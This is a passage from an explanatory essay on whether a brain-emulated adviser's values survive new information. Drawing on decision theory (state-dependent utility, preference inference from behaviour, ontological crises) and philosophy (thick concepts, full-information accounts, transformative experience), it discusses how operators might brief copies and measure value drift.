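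Hanson's evidence is mostly about groups. The parts of one brain share values more than the members of a species do, and a firm's employees share them more than a nation's citizens do. This is a good reason to doubt that a billion copies would stay united. It is less relevant to one woman reading a briefing, because Hanson expects values to be most integrated within a single brain.

*AGI and Lock-in* discusses a case closer to hers. Designers might be able to give an AI an explicit utility function, like *u* in the formula, that learning would not change. Humans seem to store their values across many rules of thumb, intuitions and ways of thinking. If so, it is hard to be confident that a new experience will never shift them. Even a small lesson can have wide effects, as it did in the language models that learned outdated bird names and then answered as if it were the nineteenth century.

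Still, something can be spread throughout a mind and be stable. A person's grammar is spread out this way, and hearing who won an election doesn't change it, though thirty years abroad might. Her values could likewise stay the same through most news but change after long immersion in a different life.

People don't fit the model exactly. In the model, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, so the order of the evidence makes no difference. But the philosophers who judged the runaway boxcar gave different ratings depending on which case they read first. The model probably approximates the woman's reasoning well when she compares two drugs, but poorly when she faces a close moral question.

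### What her choices can't show

Suppose she still recommends the older drug after the briefing. She may not believe the trial, or she may believe it but now think a stroke is three times as bad as a damaged heart, in which case the older drug scores 67 and the replacement 55. The operators can't tell from her recommendation whether her beliefs or her values are responsible.

More recommendations would help with this example, but some differences never show up in choices. For example, two advisers, Anna and Beth, might be helping a hospital prepare for a winter that may bring an epidemic. Anna thinks there is a 50% chance of an epidemic and values every life equally. Beth thinks an epidemic is less likely, but believes that a life saved during one matters three times as much as a life saved otherwise, perhaps because a society in crisis needs every survivor.

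| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Value of a life saved in an epidemic | 1 | 2 |
| Chance multiplied by value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of no epidemic | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Value of a life saved if there is none | 1 | 2/3 |
| Chance multiplied by value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A plan that would save *x* lives in an epidemic and *y* lives otherwise is worth *x*/2 + *y*/2 to both of them, so they will agree about every plan the hospital shows them. The hospital can't tell them apart by asking them to choose between a life saved in an epidemic and a life saved without one, because only one of those winters will happen. Their choice would also depend on how likely they think an epidemic is, so it would again combine that probability with the value they place on a life saved.

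Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane analysed it in 1990. In the 1950s, Leonard Savage showed how to infer a person's probabilities from their choices, provided the choices are consistent enough. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state, which Beth denies.

Both advisers then receive a report that is nine times as likely to appear if an epidemic is coming as if one is not. Anna's odds of an epidemic rise from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90 per cent, and Beth's rise from 1:3 to 3:1, or 75 per cent. Beth also gives lives in an epidemic winter three times the weight of lives in a winter without one, so her choices weight the two winters 9:1, the same as Anna's, and they still agree about every plan.

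Suppose that operators instead edit both of them to be 90 per cent sure of an epidemic. Anna again weights the epidemic winter against the other 9 to 1, but Beth now weights it 27 to 1. If they must choose between a plan that saves 10 lives in an epidemic and one that saves 150 if there is none, Anna picks the second, by 150 to 90, and Beth picks the first, by 270 to 150. Before this edit, their probabilities had always differed, but they had never disagreed about a plan.

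Giving someone evidence is safer than installing a belief, because operators can hand over the report without knowing whether the adviser is Anna or Beth. If they install a probability of 90 per cent instead, they need to know which adviser it is, because the report justifies that figure for Anna but a much lower one for Beth. This assumes that both advisers agree on how strongly the report points to an epidemic. An ordinary briefing has the same result as an edit if the briefer announces that the chance of an epidemic is 90 per cent and the adviser simply accepts it. The briefing should therefore include the report as well as the conclusion.

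A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post about what people would want if they knew more, proposes a way to correct a person's beliefs without changing their values. If someone reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water, an AI could model how that person decides, separate their final values from their beliefs, replace the beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the decision again. The person would then ask for water. This works well for bleach because the mistake is clearly a false belief. For an adviser like Beth, the AI would first have to know how much of her caution about epidemics came from her beliefs and how much from her values.

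### Any values fit any behaviour

The problem gets worse if people can also reason badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes her biases, reasoning errors and false beliefs. They ask whether an observer who knew what she would do in every situation could work out what she wants.

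The observer couldn't, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce exactly her behaviour. Several very different people could all recommend the same drug:

- One wants patients to recover and reasons fairly well.
- One wants nothing at all and simply happens to act this way.
- One wants only to do whatever she in fact does, and always succeeds.
- One wants patients to suffer but always picks the action that serves this aim worst.

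The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe the pair, and find that this doesn't help. The woman who wants nothing is simpler to describe than the real one, since the program only has to list her behaviour and needs no account of human biases. The woman who wants suffering and always fails is about as simple as the real one, because describing her takes the same program with two minus signs added. (Program length depends somewhat on the computer language, so their result holds only for "reasonable" languages, and nobody has a full definition of those.)

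Asking her what she wants doesn't solve this problem, because speech is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires assuming that she mostly means what she says. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values always requires assumptions like this, which observation alone can't supply. They also point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

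That makes the result less worrying for an institution that knew the woman well before her capture. Her colleagues can assume that she loves her family, dislikes pain and usually tries to do what she says she is trying to do. Operators of a brain emulation could also inspect its activity. If they found that she pictures a patient's recovery and plans towards it, "she wants nothing" would describe her poorly, though they would still be assuming that this kind of activity counts as wanting. These assumptions are much safer for a person who has read a briefing than for one whose brain somebody has edited, because nobody has experience of how edited people behave.

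### Goals that no longer fit the world

So far the facts have changed, but the list of things that might happen has not. The woman knew what a stroke was in 2030, and the word means the same thing in 2040. Other discoveries change the list itself. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an artificial agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, its goal no longer refers to anything in its picture of the world.

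De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an *ontology* being the set of states and objects in an agent's model of the world. An agent could avoid such crises if its goal concerned only its own sensations, because these remain in its model whatever physics it believes in. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders want it to change the world, not just its own sensations.

The alternative is to translate the goal. De Blanc imagines an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It thinks the corridor has four squares, then learns it has five. The method uses two tables. One gives the chance that each new square corresponds to each old one, and the other translates back. A computer adjusts both tables until each version of the corridor predicts as accurately as possible where a step leads in the other version and what the agent sees there. The agent then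 values each new square according to the old squares it corresponds to.

In de Blanc's test, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, so the agent's goal was still to be at the right-hand end. The new middle square corresponded about equally to two adjacent old squares.

The middle square causes a problem. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. De Blanc's table gives the second square of the new corridor a value of 1 and the middle square a value of about 0.5, so the agent now has a second, weaker goal. Nothing it has learned about corridors justifies this addition, and another translation might have given the middle square no value. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computing for large ontologies.

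De Blanc adds that humans have such crises too. The woman would have one in the first ten minutes of every episode. Suppose that in 2029 she promised her sister that she would look after their mother. Her idea of "I" assumed there would only ever be one of her. Now there is the living woman, who is ten years older, and a copy who remembers making the promise and will be gone by evening. The facts about copying don't settle whether the copy has to keep the promise. Either answer could be faithful to what she valued in 2029, because the question didn't arise then.

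Her colleagues could have tested this with an advance question only if they had already thought of it. They can ask about copying, since she knows before her capture that it will happen and could decide then which promises her copies will inherit. When a discovery is one that nobody expected, each copy has to translate her values for herself, and a slightly different briefing might lead her to a different translation.

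### Words that judge as they describe

Ordinary moral words cause a related difficulty. Philosophers call words like "good" and "wrong" *thin*. They call words like "kind", "tactful", "selfish" and "cruel" *thick*, because using them involves both an evaluation and a good deal of description (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). A historian who calls a king cruel, for example, both describes and condemns what he did. Bernard Williams and Hilary Putnam used thick words to question whether there is a sharp line between facts and values.

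Suppose the woman doubted in 2030 that lobsters feel pain, but has since learned that they do and now calls it cruel to boil them alive. If "cruel" means "causes needless pain" plus disapproval, this fits the model easily. She disapproves of needless pain as much as she did before, and only her knowledge of lobsters has changed.

The philosopher John McDowell doubted that words like "cruel" can be split into a description and a value judgment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls his reasoning the disentangling argument. If "cruel" had a purely descriptive part, someone who didn't understand what was bad about cruelty should be able to learn that part and apply the word correctly to new cases. But "causes needless pain" doesn't quite work as the description, because humiliating someone may be cruel without causing any pain, and whether pain is needless is partly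 a moral question. If only someone who sees the point of condemning cruelty can tell what counts as cruel, then learning that something is cruel always involves more than learning a fact.

Defenders of the separation reply that the descriptive part may exist without any short phrase for it, just as people recognise a friend's face without being able to describe it. They also reply that an outsider might need to understand why others condemn cruelty without having to share their condemnation, as an anthropologist can learn what counts as sacrilege in a religion without following it. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, examines the argument as an attack on non-cognitivism, roughly the view that moral judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts, and concludes that it assumes too much about what non-cognitivists are committed to.

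The anthropologist's case is a strong one, but it shows only that separation is possible for someone who takes care over it.

A briefing writer may pass on a judgment along with a fact. The sentence "By 2040 most doctors regard the old treatment as cruel" gives the woman a fact about doctors and encourages her to agree with them. The writer could instead describe the treatment, what patients felt and what the alternatives were, which would take more words but leave more of the judgment to her.

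### What she would want if she knew everything

People's actual desires are a poor guide to what is good for them, so philosophers have long asked what a person would want with better information. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. *Full-information accounts* identify a person's good with what that person would want if fully informed. If this idea works, "her values, applied to 2040" has a clear meaning even on questions that the saved person's 2030 opinions don't cover.

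Richard Brandt's 1979 version tests desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at the right moment. Brandt counts the desires that survive as rational. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, who should ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

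In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the informed self advises the actual self. Someone who wants to see a film has a good reason to look up the times, but a fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want for the actual self. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) quotes his definition, in which a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his real situation with full, vivid information and no errors of reasoning.

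Velleman's objection to Brandt is that the same facts can be presented in different ways, all of them accurate, and can move people differently. The philosophers' answers to the disease problem are a small example. There may then be no single answer to what someone would want after picturing the facts. One could show the person every presentation, but the order could also affect what they want.

Connie Rosati has a different worry, that the adviser may no longer be enough like the person. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, describes someone who freely points out friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, and may then advise more tact. But a person without empathy may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order it just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would.

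In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that people's motives also include ideals about what kind of person to be. Someone who lacks empathy but wishes she had more does have a reason to listen. This reply applies only to people who hold such ideals. The woman presumably does, since the institution chose her for her character. Before her capture, she could say which changes in herself she would welcome.

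### Sampling lives and forgetting them

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel (1994) calls the full-information approach unworkable and questions how anyone could become fully informed. He argues that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has spent years as a nun can't then find out what it is like to be a soldier who has never prayed.

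The most promising solution is amnesia, in which the adviser lives one possible life, forgets it before living the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. crazy88, who co-wrote the LessWrong post on ideal advisers, sets out Sobel's two objections. The first is that remembering a life all at once, from a very different point of view, may be nothing like living it, so the adviser may be unable to judge it fairly. The second is that the process might drive the adviser mad.

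Operators could carry out the first half of this experiment by starting several copies of the woman from a snapshot and giving each a different life, and they could be sure that no life had influenced another. They couldn't carry out the second half, because nobody knows how to combine the copies' memories in one mind, so the copies could only report to one another in words.

The post on ideal advisers suggests a parliament, based on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which several versions of a person, each with a different history, settle questions by voting and trading. No member has to forget anything, but none has lived all the lives, so each may misjudge the others. Somebody also has to choose the members, and if most possible lives would drive a person mad, a random selection would produce a parliament whose members were mostly mad.

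Other replies reject Sobel's demand for experience. The commenter who proposed replacing a person's beliefs points out that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, but that is no reason to give him heroin. Living a life can distort a person's judgement of it as well as inform it, so that judgement isn't automatically right.

In *Against utilitarianism*, the pseudonymous writer gwern argues that Sobel's case depends on the adviser never making a mistake. No method of making moral decisions could meet that standard, and an adviser who is allowed occasional mistakes doesn't need complete information. Norlin similarly says that Rosati's arguments count against knowing everything about one's options, but not against knowing everything one is capable of knowing.

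That seems enough to make the idea usable for an institution. crazy88's post points out that a method of finding out what is good for someone only has to be reasonably accurate, whereas a definition of it has to be right in every case. The hospital needs to know what the woman would want if she had read the trials, and she can read them without living as a nun or a soldier.

### A daughter she has never met

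Some knowledge may still be impossible to convey in a briefing. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* when it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. Having a child is the usual example. Paul argues that people can't rationally choose such experiences by imagining what they will be like, because they don't yet know, and the experience will change their preferences.

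Suppose the living woman had a daughter in 2034. A copy of her saved in 2030 can learn the girl's name, look at photographs and read her school reports. The living woman would give up almost anything for her daughter, and the copy wouldn't. It is hard to say whether the copy lacks knowledge or a value. If the copy lacks knowledge of what it is like to love this child, her briefing is incomplete, and completing it would change her values.

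One reply to Paul is that people needn't base their choices on what an experience will feel like. They can value being a good parent or having a close relationship without knowing how it feels. The copy can likewise recognise that the girl matters enormously to her mother and take that into account. Another reply is to weigh both the values a person has now and those she will have later. But the woman of 2030 and the mother of 2040 would probably set the weights differently.

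None of this matters for most of the hospital's questions, but waking up as a copy may itself be transformative. The woman couldn't have known what it would be like when she agreed to it, and every copy goes through it before starting work.

### Where the separation holds

Whether new knowledge changes the woman's values depends largely on the subject. In 2030 she can say exactly what she would recommend if the older drug turned out to damage the hearts of 25 in every 1,000 patients. She can also say something useful about quarantines, though a new disease may raise considerations she hadn't thought of. If the hospital asks in 2040 whether a new kind of artificial mind can be a patient, she may not be able to answer from her 2030 values.

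How much a briefing changes a copy's values is also a matter of degree, and operators could try to measure it. They might describe 200 pieces of news to an unbriefed copy, ask her to predict how she would respond to each, and then check how often a briefed copy does what she predicted. People change about 20 per cent of their survey answers in two weeks anyway, so a match of 78 per cent would not be alarming. If the match were 78 per cent on medical questions but 55 per cent on questions about artificial minds, operators should be much more careful with the second kind. Some of the gap could come from the unbriefed copy predicting her own reactions badly rather than from a change in her values.

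A changed verdict has to meet some standard to count as learning. Shemmer imagines a person's fully informed self going through a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. The converted self wants the actual self to convert too, but the actual self has no good reason to. Shemmer proposes that advice must be justifiable, at least in principle, to the person it is for. That person needn't understand the justification, as long as someone they have good reason to trust could.

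By this test, the briefed copy of the woman has learned something if she could justify her new verdict to her unbriefed self, or to someone that self would reasonably trust. Her change of mind about the drug passes easily. A conversion during the briefing would fail, even if there was nothing unreasonable about it. The test fits the definition of value drift, but also lets the earlier self rely on a trusted expert when the facts are too difficult for her.

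The standard does favour the earlier self. Shemmer argues that the resulting account clashes with ordinary ideas of what is good for people, and someone in 2030 may have moral blind spots that no argument would remove in a day. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an overly cautious institution might forbid any reasoning that could change its values, and so end progress in philosophy. It also mentions that all sufficiently open-minded reasoners might eventually reach similar conclusions. If so, holding copies to the views of 2030 would only delay those conclusions.

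The woman can settle part of this herself by leaving instructions before her capture, though these could be mistaken too. She might ask the operators to treat any weakening of her views on patients' consent as drift, whatever reasons a copy gives, but to let her copies change their minds about animals if they find the evidence persuasive.
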